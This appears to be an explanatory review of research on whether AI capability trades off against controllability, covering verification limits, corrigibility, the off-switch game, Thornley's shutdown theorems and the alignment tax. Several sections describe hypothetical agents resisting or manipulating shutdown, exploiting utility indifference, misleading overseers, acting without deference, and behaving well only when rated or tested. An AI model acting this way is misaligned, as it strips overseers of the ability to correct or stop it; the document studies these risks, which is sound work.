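Pérez-Acle studies a setting in which an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper reads the code and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for what is allowed and another for what is forbidden. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that for each of three simple rules, no such pair of rulebooks can be both correct and complete.

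| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any rule judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

A forbidden action happens at a definite step, so a record of the run up to that step proves the violation, but no finite record proves that the action will never happen. Leaks of secrets are harder to prove. Suppose the gatekeeper runs two copies of a program with different secrets, and one publishes a result while the other stays silent. The silent copy may have stopped, which would leak the secret, or it may only be slow.

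One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved. Tests of up to a million steps find no unsafe behavior, but proving the program safe would also prove the conjecture.

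A program that the gatekeeper can't certify may still be safe. The Goldbach program has never misbehaved and may well never do so, so a cautious gatekeeper who refuses it probably loses a harmless program. Pérez-Acle says explicitly that the theorems don't show that deployed agents fail or how likely harm is. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat the gatekeeper indicated that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. The theorems therefore matter most if the assistant is trying to get something past the gatekeeper.

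Another result shows that any correct rulebook of n bits omits some compliant program of about n bits. One such program contains the rulebook, searches it for a certificate that permits this very program, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A correct rulebook contains no such certificate, so the program never performs the action and is safe. A gatekeeper who is sure that the rulebook is correct can follow this reasoning and add the program to the permitted list, but the longer rulebook then has an omission of its own. Although no rulebook is ever complete, there is no ceiling at which rulebooks stop improving, and a conserved tradeoff would require such a ceiling.

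The gatekeeper can also stop trying to judge every program. Pérez-Acle works out when a checkable list can contain everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse, with programs in between left to its discretion. A developer could, for instance, promise to admit only programs whose loops all have a fixed limit. Any safe and useful program outside the promise is then lost, and the theorem doesn't determine how large that loss is.

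Time limits on programs make every rule checkable, but a checker that is always right must use almost the whole limit on some programs. In the worst case, checking a program therefore takes about as long as running it.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restrictions of this kind fail once a system can rewrite itself. The paper defines AGI as a system that can express any computation and keep modifying itself without a fixed end. It first claims that no procedure can certify such systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time.

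Real computers are finite, which suggests a way around the limit. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could restrict AI to finite designs that always halt, because a checker could then examine every case. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this works in principle for one fixed machine, although the check may take too long to be practical. Gumbau Mezquita's objection is that a self-modifying system will turn into other machines, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures.

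The second claim is that no procedure can determine in every case whether a system certified safe today will still be safe after its next modification. This again follows from Rice's theorem, applied to the property of staying safe. Gumbau Mezquita argues that appointing a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and therefore needs its own supervisor.

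A developer can address much of this problem by having the system reject any modification that lacks a proof that it preserves safety. Nobody then has to decide whether every modification is safe, but the system also rejects safe improvements that lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses similar measures, such as software that carries its own proof, and calls them structural sacrifices because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. That is correct, but the paper does not measure how much they give up, and most users might be satisfied with a system that gives up only a little.

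The dichotomy between safety and generality also depends on an unusual definition. Gumbau Mezquita calls a system narrow once its behaviour has stopped evolving. A fixed model that could do every job in the economy would therefore count as narrow, and the theorem about modification would not apply to it. The invariant in the paper's central obstruction, the "Expressivity Invariant", is the answer to a yes-or-no question (whether a universal checker exists), although the name sounds like a conservation law. It can't be used to calculate how much control is lost for a given gain in generality, whereas an engineer can use the size of Bode's integral to calculate how much amplification a given reduction will cause.

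### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that a system can have at most two of three properties. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
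- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses a program, G, that runs the system, A, on the question of whether G always stops. If A outputs yes, G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A cannot output yes, because G would then run forever, and it cannot output no, because G would then stop. A must therefore abstain, and so G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps and prove that G stops, so a human can solve a problem that A cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, to determining whether a path connects two points in a network, and to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

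The theorem is correct, but the loss of capability it describes depends on what the users assume about A. If they stop assuming that A is accurate, they can no longer prove that G stops. A's failure to answer the question about G then no longer shows that it falls short of human-level reasoning, even though A itself hasn't changed. A second system that assumed A was accurate could also answer the question about G, but it would face an equivalent question about itself.

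Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans are generally exempt from such limits, and they say that looser definitions, under which a system could have all three properties, may be good enough in practice. An overseer who wants a trustworthy system must accept that it will sometimes answer "don't know". The proof guarantees this for only one kind of problem, which hardly anyone would need solved.

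### Counting safe policies

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and calls safe machine learning a logical contradiction. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of good behaviour, but that they could teach those rules completely only with examples drawn from such a list. The same argument would imply that networks cannot learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for that either, yet they learn to do so from a tiny share of all possible photographs.

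Yao supports the contradiction with a set of theorems. One counts the possible policies that take n yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. There are 2ⁿ combinations of inputs and two possible outputs for each, which makes 2^(2ⁿ) possible policies. If exactly one is safe, the safe share is 1 in 16 at n = 2 and 1 in 65,536 at n = 4. Yao's graph labels n as capability, so safety seems to vanish as capability grows.

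The count applies to policies drawn at random, and nobody builds AI that way. By the same count, any exactly specified competent policy is just as rare. For example, the rule "answer yes if more than half of the inputs are yes" is also 1 policy in 65,536 at n = 4, and one in more than 10³⁰⁸ at n = 10. Yet a programmer can write it in one line, and a single artificial neuron can compute it. Rarity therefore doesn't show that a safe policy is impossible to build, since the same argument would rule out competent policies.

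The argument also depends heavily on the premise that only one policy is safe. Suppose instead that just one of the 16 possible inputs at n = 4 is dangerous, and that safety requires only that a policy answer no to that input. Half of all policies are then safe. If competence fixes the answers to the other 15 inputs, two policies are fully competent, and one of them is safe.

Yao also claims that safe policies take up zero volume in the space of possible networks. The proof sketch shows that small changes can push a network across the boundary between safe and unsafe. That makes the boundary thin, but the safe region can still have volume, just as an island has area although its coastline has none. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 simple policies drawn at random (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. This is evidence against the claim, because random draws would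 never hit a set of zero volume.

The theorem on verification is sounder. Yao shows that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. One bad input is enough to prove a policy unsafe, but proving it safe requires ruling out every bad input, and no known method does this quickly for all policies. Unlike Rice's theorem, this result applies to finite systems. Yao extends it to systems with a permitted error rate, but only if that rate is smaller than the smallest error the system could make, so a policy must still be perfectly safe to pass.

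Testing becomes possible once some failure rate above zero is acceptable. About 300 random tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Yao argues that society will demand a rate below one in a billion, which takes about 3 billion tests. Yao's example is an AI that makes 1,000 decisions per second, which could complete that many tests in about 35 days. It is harder to ensure that the tests resemble the situations the system will meet and that somebody can recognise a failure.

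Yao's best reply is that an advanced AI will not meet situations at random. A powerful optimiser with the wrong goals will look for the rare cases where its safeguards fail, and it may behave well during tests to pass them. This is a good reason to care about worst cases, and it fits Pérez-Acle's finding that adversarial programs cause the trouble. But the argument assumes the system already has the wrong goals, which the theorems about counting and checking do not establish.

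Another of Yao's theorems is more directly relevant to the tradeoff. It holds that training for capability generally works against safety, because it rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. Yao sketches a verbal argument for this without a calculation, and experiments can test the claim directly.

### Scope and the cost of oversight

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, return to Ashby's law and use it to put a price on control. They model oversight as a gate that can block a system's actions, and the gate must distinguish at least as many kinds of behaviour as the system displays. They measure this diversity in bits as

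log₂(1 + MS),

where M is scope, the size of the set of tasks that the system may attempt, and S is capability, the share of those tasks that it covers. Since S cannot exceed 1, the diversity cannot exceed log₂(1 + M), and the cost of maintaining the gate is at most a constant times that amount. This upper bound grows with scope and doesn't contain capability at all.

If M is 1,023, the gate needs about 9 bits when the system covers half of the tasks and 10 bits when it covers them all. Doubling capability adds one bit, so the number of bits still rises with capability below the upper bound, but slowly. Widening the scope about a thousandfold, to 1,048,575 tasks, raises the bound from 10 bits to 20. Li and Lu conclude that the difficulty of safe deployment depends on how widely a company chooses to deploy a system, not on how good the model is.

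If that is right, a company could make a system much better at a fixed set of tasks without losing control of it. But in the model, oversight begins to erode once the gate distinguishes fewer kinds of behaviour than the system displays. Oversight can then collapse quickly, and rebuilding it takes far more effort than maintaining it would have.

Scope is separate from capability partly by definition. Li and Lu measure capability as a share of a fixed set of tasks, so a model that learns a task outside that set counts as having more scope. In general-purpose systems, the two usually grow together.

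The slow growth in oversight effort also depends on the assumption that each extra bit of discrimination takes the same effort. Under that assumption, going from ten bits to twenty doubles the effort, while the number of kinds of behaviour rises from 1,024 to more than a million. If overseers had to learn to recognise each kind separately, the effort would rise about a thousandfold. Li and Lu acknowledge that their conclusion about scope no longer holds unconditionally if diversity follows a different formula.

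They also consider experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully trains a stronger one, which might seem to break Ashby's law. They reply that the weaker model teaches by sending a training signal, and does not guard against everything the stronger model might do. This reply concedes a good deal, because if teaching can remove dangerous behaviours before deployment, the gate has fewer of them to recognise.

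No measurements yet support the model's account of control in deployed systems. In its central figure, the demands on the gate rise with the size of a small learning system's internal representation and exceed the gate's resources at a size of about three, while performance stays almost perfect throughout. Li and Lu label the figure "Conceptual, not empirical", and they report that nobody has yet measured a deployed system in the state they warn about, where capability has emerged but the gate cannot meet the demands on it.

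## The case for a hard limit from the incentives of goal-directed agents

An overseer needs little information to press a stop button, but the button works only if the system doesn't interfere with it. According to the incentive argument, an agent that is good at pursuing a goal will usually have reason to interfere, because it can't achieve the goal once it is shut down. On this view, more effective agents are less willing to accept correction, whatever their goal.

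### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that accepts correction. Such an agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and any successor it builds is corrigible too. Soares and colleagues expected most agents not to be corrigible by default. An agent that maximises some quantity U will usually get more U if it keeps maximising U, so it has a reason to resist a change of goal, even if it understands that its programmers chose U by mistake.

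The simplest case is a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. One part of the function rewards normal work, and another rewards shutting down after a press. The difficulty is choosing how large to make the shutdown reward.

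Suppose that normal work is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 of the 10, the agent can change that probability to 0.1 or 0.9. If shutting down is worth less than 7.75, the agent gains by making a press less likely. If it is worth more than 10.25, the agent gains by making a press more likely, perhaps by misbehaving until the programmers react. The less the agent has to give up to interfere, the narrower the safe range, and when it gives up nothing, only a shutdown reward of exactly 10 is safe. Erring on the high side does not solve the problem because, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out, an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but does no useful work.

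Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the agent's reward for shutting down to equal the reward it expects from continuing. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent using their version shuts down when the shutdown button is pressed and won't sacrifice any work just to make a press more or less likely. But it also won't sacrifice any work to keep shutdown possible. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will leave out the stop command to save the slightest effort, because the adjustment makes up for any reward it would lose from a worse shutdown.

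The agent can also exploit the adjustment. Suppose its work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. The agent can build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the work is worth 10, and the adjustment makes shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent therefore expects 10 instead of 5, so it prefers to build the arm.

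Soares and colleagues thought that a different style of reasoning might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder, because an agent that acts exactly like a task maximiser until its stop button is pressed cannot also spend effort on staying stoppable. This is a tradeoff, although adding a stop command to a crane may reduce its capability very little. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) later designed a safety layer for utility maximisers and proved that it works in a large set of model worlds. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its key elements, but a sufficiently strong hostile force could still break it.

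Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader argument in a later essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. People want AI that can bring about a specific and unlikely result, such as a cure for cancer, over a long period and despite surprises. He argues that a system able to do this will behave as if it cares about the result. The argument extends to corrigibility, though the essay does not discuss it. A planner that finds a way around every obstacle will tend to treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle, so corrigibility requires an exception that conflicts with the rest of its planning.

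This is a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't prove that the exception is impossible. A surgeon, for example, may work through every complication and still stop when the patient withdraws consent. The essay also argues that the understanding people need to aim an AI system would make the system more capable, probably before it made the system safe. If so, better understanding can increase both capability and control, and the danger is that capability increases first.

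### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the machine a different goal. That goal is the same as the human's, but the machine is uncertain what it is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Switching off is worth 0 to both.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who always chose correctly would approve the action if it were good and block it if it were bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, deferring is worth 6(1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q. The machine then defers only if q is below 0.4.

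More generally, if the machine has confidence p that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10q. When p is above one half, the machine defers only if q is less than 1 − p, that is, if the human is less likely to be wrong than the machine.

| Machine's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which it stops deferring |
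|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

This is a real tradeoff between the machine's knowledge and its deference. At 95 per cent confidence, it ignores an overseer who is wrong one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine with any real doubt about an action's sign strictly prefers to defer to a perfectly rational human, while a machine with no doubt defers only to a perfect one. When the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

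σ²r − |μ|c,

where r is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to beliefs and human errors of any form, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

In this game, the machine can sometimes produce more value by acting without deferring to the human. If its 95 per cent confidence is accurate and the human errs one time in ten, acting is worth 9 on average and deferring is worth 8.5. If the machine is overconfident and the true probability is 60 per cent, it still acts and averages 2, whereas deferring would have averaged 5. Human control is most valuable when the machine's confidence is wrong, but an overconfident machine is less likely to defer.

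The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the loss from a bad action is 100 instead of 10, a machine with 95 per cent confidence defers to anyone who errs less than about 34 per cent of the time. The threshold still falls as confidence rises, to about 9 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. But a machine that gives heavy weight to rare disasters can be highly confident and still defer to a mediocre overseer.

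A designer could also make the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the machine's incentive to defer but eventually lowers the value it produces, which is highest when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from. Their model assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of further information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

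### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what its owner wants. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order, and autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns on average compared with always obeying. A robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys. The paper proves that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the human never gives a bad one.

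For example, suppose an owner gives the best order, worth 10, nine times out of ten and otherwise gives one worth nothing. An obedient robot averages 9, while one that has learned the owner's preferences averages 10 and obeys 90 per cent of the time. Obedience therefore loses an average of 1 per order, entirely because of the owner's mistakes. The loss depends on the quality of the orders and would be zero for a perfect owner, so the example doesn't imply that capability and controllability add up to a fixed total.

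The robot may also have the wrong model of what its owner wants. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some of the features that determined the owner's preferences. The robot became less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than a fully obedient one. Adding irrelevant features instead made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a fully obedient one.

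They then had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether its model could account for each one on its own. If it often could not, the robot treated its model as incomplete and kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when the model was missing features and just as well when it was not. Some of the apparent loss from obedience therefore came from a poor method for choosing when to disobey. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

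### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, drops the assumption that the agent maximises a utility function. He asks what follows from weaker conditions on its preferences, where "prefers" describes a pattern in the agent's choices and implies nothing about feelings. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. His first theorem applies to an agent that meets six conditions:

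- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It predicts its own next choice and plans accordingly.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- It does not care how probability is divided among outcomes that it ranks equally.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
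- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it prefers.

Such an agent tries to prevent a button press if it prefers what will happen without one, and tries to cause a press if it prefers what will happen after one.

An agent could still have no preference either way, but a further theorem implies that such cases are rare. It assumes completeness, which means that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it ranks 5 facts in a short run equal to 3 in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a long run to 5 in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference about how long it runs in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs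 of a short run and a long run.

Interference normally takes effort, which might deter the agent. Thornley's theorem on patience shows how much effort it would accept. The theorem assumes completeness, the first and fifth conditions above, and that the agent ranks two histories equally if they match in when shutdown occurs and in how far it achieves its goals at each step. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down after the first step and running through the second without finding anything. It must then be willing to give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it finding 101 later. A more patient agent would give up more.

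Long projects require patience, so this is a tradeoff between usefulness and control. Developers could train agents to value early results more, though this would make them less useful. They could also make the button harder to disable. If disabling it took as much effort as finding 200 facts, an agent that valued later facts no more than earlier ones would not disable it to gain 101 facts. The tradeoff therefore depends partly on the security around the agent, which developers can improve without making the agent less patient.

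Like Bode's, the theorems apply to every design that meets their conditions, but they do not show that capability and control add up to a fixed total. Thornley presents them as a guide to finding solutions, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that some ordinary agents already do. In Thornley's setting, nobody has asked the agent to stop. Such a request is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about consequences may then want to shut down, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares what people want will also distinguish between honouring a request and thwarting it, which violates the third condition.

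Thornley doubts that developers could rely on training for this. An agent that learns not to block its shutdown button might still build a decoy, mislead the person about to press the real one, or find an opportunity valuable enough to outweigh its aversion to blocking it. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of doing everything people want and still care enough about them to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is a fair objection to using the theorems as evidence of existential risk, but controllability is more demanding, since an agent that ignores a stop request over a small matter is harder to control even if it would never cause a catastrophe.

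Other theorems concern what most possible goals would lead an agent to do. Thorstad discusses a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training leaves every goal consistent with the training data equally likely. They construct unfamiliar situations in which most of those goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that real systems generalise from training, so a model that refuses to steal a garden snake will probably refuse to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) responds to an earlier argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues with the related objection that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave.

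### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would prefer 5 facts to 4 if both runs were short or both were long. Having no preference between a short run and a long one differs from ranking them equally, because adding a fact to one would not make the agent prefer it. Similarly, a person torn between two careers may remain torn after one employer offers slightly more money.

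Thorstad describes experiments that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others published in 2026. Their agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. The training rewarded agents for collecting coins efficiently and for varying how long they ran. The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the run length, which is highest when every available length is equally likely. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

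Thorstad points out that this definition of usefulness doesn't count the coins an agent gives up by being neutral. Suppose the best short run yields 1 coin and the best long run yields 10. An agent that always delays shutdown collects 10, while a perfectly neutral one averages 5.5. Both score 100 per cent for usefulness. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent can lose nearly half of the coins, and with more lengths it can lose a larger share. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

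Neutrality makes an agent less useful only when the agent's choices affect how long it runs, so an agent with a fixed working day might be just as useful. But if a delivery robot needs to recharge to keep working, strict neutrality would lead it to recharge only about half the time. Developers would need some way to distinguish routine maintenance from resistance to shutdown.

### Safety ranked above the task

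Another approach is to make the agent value safety so highly that no success at its task can outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining this kind of ranking, called a non-Archimedean utility, with the two approaches above. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent a score that rewards five things, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the agent always waits for approval in a one-step version of the off-switch game.

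Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1. If every irreversible action incurs the full penalty, weights of 43, 23, 22 and 21 on the other four parts are enough. Acting without approval then loses the agent 86 points, while lying, irreversible effects and the task could together gain it at most 85. The design drops Thornley's assumption that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button. The task's value also has a ceiling, which answers his worry that a large enough prize could outweigh the agent's aversion. The agent must still learn to recognise every form of interference.

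The drawback is that the agent asks permission even when its judgment is better than the overseer's. In the worked example, a machine whose 95 per cent confidence is accurate would average 9 by acting, but only 8.5 by waiting for a person who errs one time in ten, and the person would have to spend time on every decision. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on balance also assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever the evidence suggests that its action would do more harm than shutdown.

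Nayebi extends the result to tasks with many steps, but only if the safety margins, which measure the gaps between the weights, exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Here M limits the size of the reward in one step, and γ is the value the agent places on each step relative to the one before. The smallest margin is less than the weight on irreversible effects, and M is more than 4.5 times that weight, so the theorem covers only agents with γ below 0.1, which value each step at less than a tenth of the one before. An agent that impatient would be unsuited to most long projects. More patient agents with the same design may also be corrigible, but this theorem does not prove it.

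### Agents that do not maximise utility

Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether, but some ways of doing so would make the agent useless. Without Thornley's second condition, the agent would not plan even one step ahead, and without the sixth, it could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty.

A more practical option is an agent whose planning does not extend to its own shutdown. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero plans very well within a game, but its planning does not include the possibility that people could turn it off, and it has no means of stopping them. The assumption that the agent can foresee and influence shutdown therefore does not hold. Such an agent can do fewer kinds of work, because managing a company's computers, for example, requires taking into account what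 turns them off.

Developers can also build an agent that takes its goal from its latest instruction, so that an order to stop replaces the previous goal. Such an agent lacks the fixed ranking of outcomes that the theorems assume. Thorstad compares it to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Language models that follow instructions are more like this agent than like an explicit utility maximiser, since nobody writes a utility function for them. But an attacker who can give such an agent instructions can make it drop its task just as easily.

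Soares's argument about planning suggests this arrangement may not last. Developers want agents that persist through long, difficult tasks, and training that rewards persistence could also teach an agent to work around a stop order. None of the theorems shows whether it will, because that depends on what the agent learns in training. Researchers can test this in trained models.

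## The case that the tradeoff can shrink or disappear

The theorems about limits and incentives don't establish how much capability a developer must give up for a given amount of control. Many researchers expect that amount to fall. Some accept that control reduces capability and want to reduce the loss. Others argue that following instructions is itself a skill, so control and capability should often grow together.

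### The alignment tax

What people give up to make an AI aligned is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add. Christiano described someone who wants an AI to be competent and to robustly try to do what they want. If those two wishes conflict, the tax is whatever that person loses by insisting on the second.

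Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, separates what a system is trying to do from how good it is at doing it. Competence may improve with time, but he expects alignment to remain a problem even in sophisticated systems. A comment under *AI alignment landscape*, his post about that talk, notes that his diagram applies the alignment tax only to alignment, not to work that merely makes a system more competent.

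LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax to include developers' time and computing power, not just benchmark scores. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum, where an aligned system is useless and people must choose between unaligned AI and none. Between these extremes, companies and governments can agree to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. Christiano suggests reducing it by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align, or by finding ways to align existing algorithms without making them perform worse.

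### Dials that will not go away

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that every plan for safe AI will contain dials that trade safety for capability. Longer testing takes staff and computing power away from the next model. If people must understand a system's plan before the system carries it out, it can't use plans they can't understand. Restricting its access to money or the internet, or making it strictly obey laws and customs, also makes it less useful. Byrnes dislikes these dials because ambitious or desperate people will turn them towards capability, but he thinks it is a mistake to reject a safety plan merely because it has one.

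Byrnes would instead ask how large the tax is, starting with whether it is infinite. It is infinite if an unsafe AI could do things that a safe one could not do with any amount of extra time, money or computing power. Even then, the plan may be worth keeping if the safe AI could do safety research better than people can, since it might find a better plan. Otherwise, Byrnes would reject the plan. If the tax is finite, he wants it as low as possible.

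One commenter replying to Byrnes pointed out that a list of examples is a weak way to show that something is inevitable, and asked what a counterexample would look like. In a counterexample, even the most cautious people would have to see no point in further checks. They might be certain that the system was safe, which the commenter considered wildly improbable. Or they might think the checks useless because the system could hide its faults, but then they would object to deploying it at all, which is also a choice between safety and capability. This is a reasonable defence of the dial claim, but it doesn't establish how large the tradeoff is, and a permanent tradeoff can still shrink. If automation cuts a month of testing to a day, developers still have to decide how much to test, but they lose far less by testing thoroughly.

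Holtman, who designed the safety layer for utility maximisers, agreed that the dials are inevitable but disliked calling the loss of capability a tax. He argued that lawmakers need dials whose settings they can check and enforce, and that the word "tax" makes a safety rule sound like a burden to avoid. Byrnes agreed that outsiders should be able to check the settings, but replied that more people will comply with a tax of 0.1 per cent than with one of 80 per cent, however good the enforcement.

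### Choosing from a restricted set

*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* claims more generally that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some unsafe agent achieves more. The essay doesn't prove this, but a short argument supports a weaker version. Safe designs are a subset of all designs, so the best safe design can't achieve more than the best design overall.

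The same argument applies to control. Let F(c) be the highest capability of any design with a control score of at least c. Raising c can only remove designs from the list, so F(c) either falls or stays the same. The cost of requiring a control score of c is therefore

F(0) − F(c) ≥ 0.

The inequality doesn't determine how much capability is lost by requiring control, or whether that loss will stay the same. Among the toy designs A, B and C, requiring a control score of at least 75 left only C, which was 20 points less capable than A. Design D, which scored 88 for capability, also met the requirement and cut the loss to 2 points. If the next design scored 95 for capability and 80 for control, the loss would be zero. If it instead scored 98 and 40, the loss would rise to 10 points, although the controllable designs would be no worse than before.

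The essay's claim is stronger than the inequality, because it requires the unsafe agent to do strictly better. A comment under the essay suggests that practically every agent is safe below some capability threshold, probably not far above an average human, and that more and more agents are unsafe above it. If so, the tax would be close to zero for weak systems and appear only as systems become more capable, so a low tax today would be poor evidence about the future.

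The inequality also applies to the best designs that could exist, while developers compare the best ones they have found. Because their search is imperfect, a restriction can improve it. If a safety requirement steers training away from patterns that work only on the training data, the restricted model may perform better than the unrestricted one. A measured tax can therefore be negative even if the inequality holds.

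### Control as a capability

*Alignment and capabilities* questions whether the two are distinct. If alignment means doing what the programmers intend, and the programmers of a chess system intend it to win, then a system that wins more often is both more aligned and more capable. The essay also cites a 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues at OpenAI, who proposed debate between AI systems as a way to align them and found that debate improved accuracy at classifying images.

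The chess example depends on a very broad definition of alignment. A program that wins every game might still have no working stop button, so it isn't necessarily more controllable. The argument is stronger for systems that take instructions in ordinary language. A model that misunderstands a request can't carry it out reliably, even if it is trained to obey, and a model that understands corrections needs fewer of them. An unreliable system is also less useful, because someone has to check its work, which takes up some of the time it was supposed to save.

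*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that if a technique improves both alignment and capability, even developers who care only about capability will adopt it. According to *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, several lines of research have already advanced both. Kornai and colleagues, quoted in Wiktionary, promise a "safety dividend" from a proposal in which more rational systems are both more capable and safer.

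The strongest objection is that a model may be able to comply without being disposed to. Suppose a model understands 80 per cent of its instructions and complies with 95 per cent of those, so it follows 76 per cent overall. Its successor understands 99 per cent. If the successor complies at the same rate, it follows 94 per cent overall, and control has improved along with capability. If it complies with only 75 per cent of the instructions it understands, it follows 74 per cent overall, and the more capable model is slightly harder to direct.

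A comment on *Alignment and capabilities* explains why compliance might fall. Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases a model's rewards on people's ratings of its outputs. Some failures may be inherent in this method, in which case applying more of it to a better model would not fix them. The comment's example is the "training game", in which a model learns to do whatever earns a high rating. Such a model would need to understand its overseers very well, but it might behave differently when nobody was rating it.

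This view is therefore most convincing for directing a system, which depends heavily on the system understanding what people want. It is less convincing for stopping a system, because a stop order is easy to understand and extra capability may help the system evade the order more than obey it.

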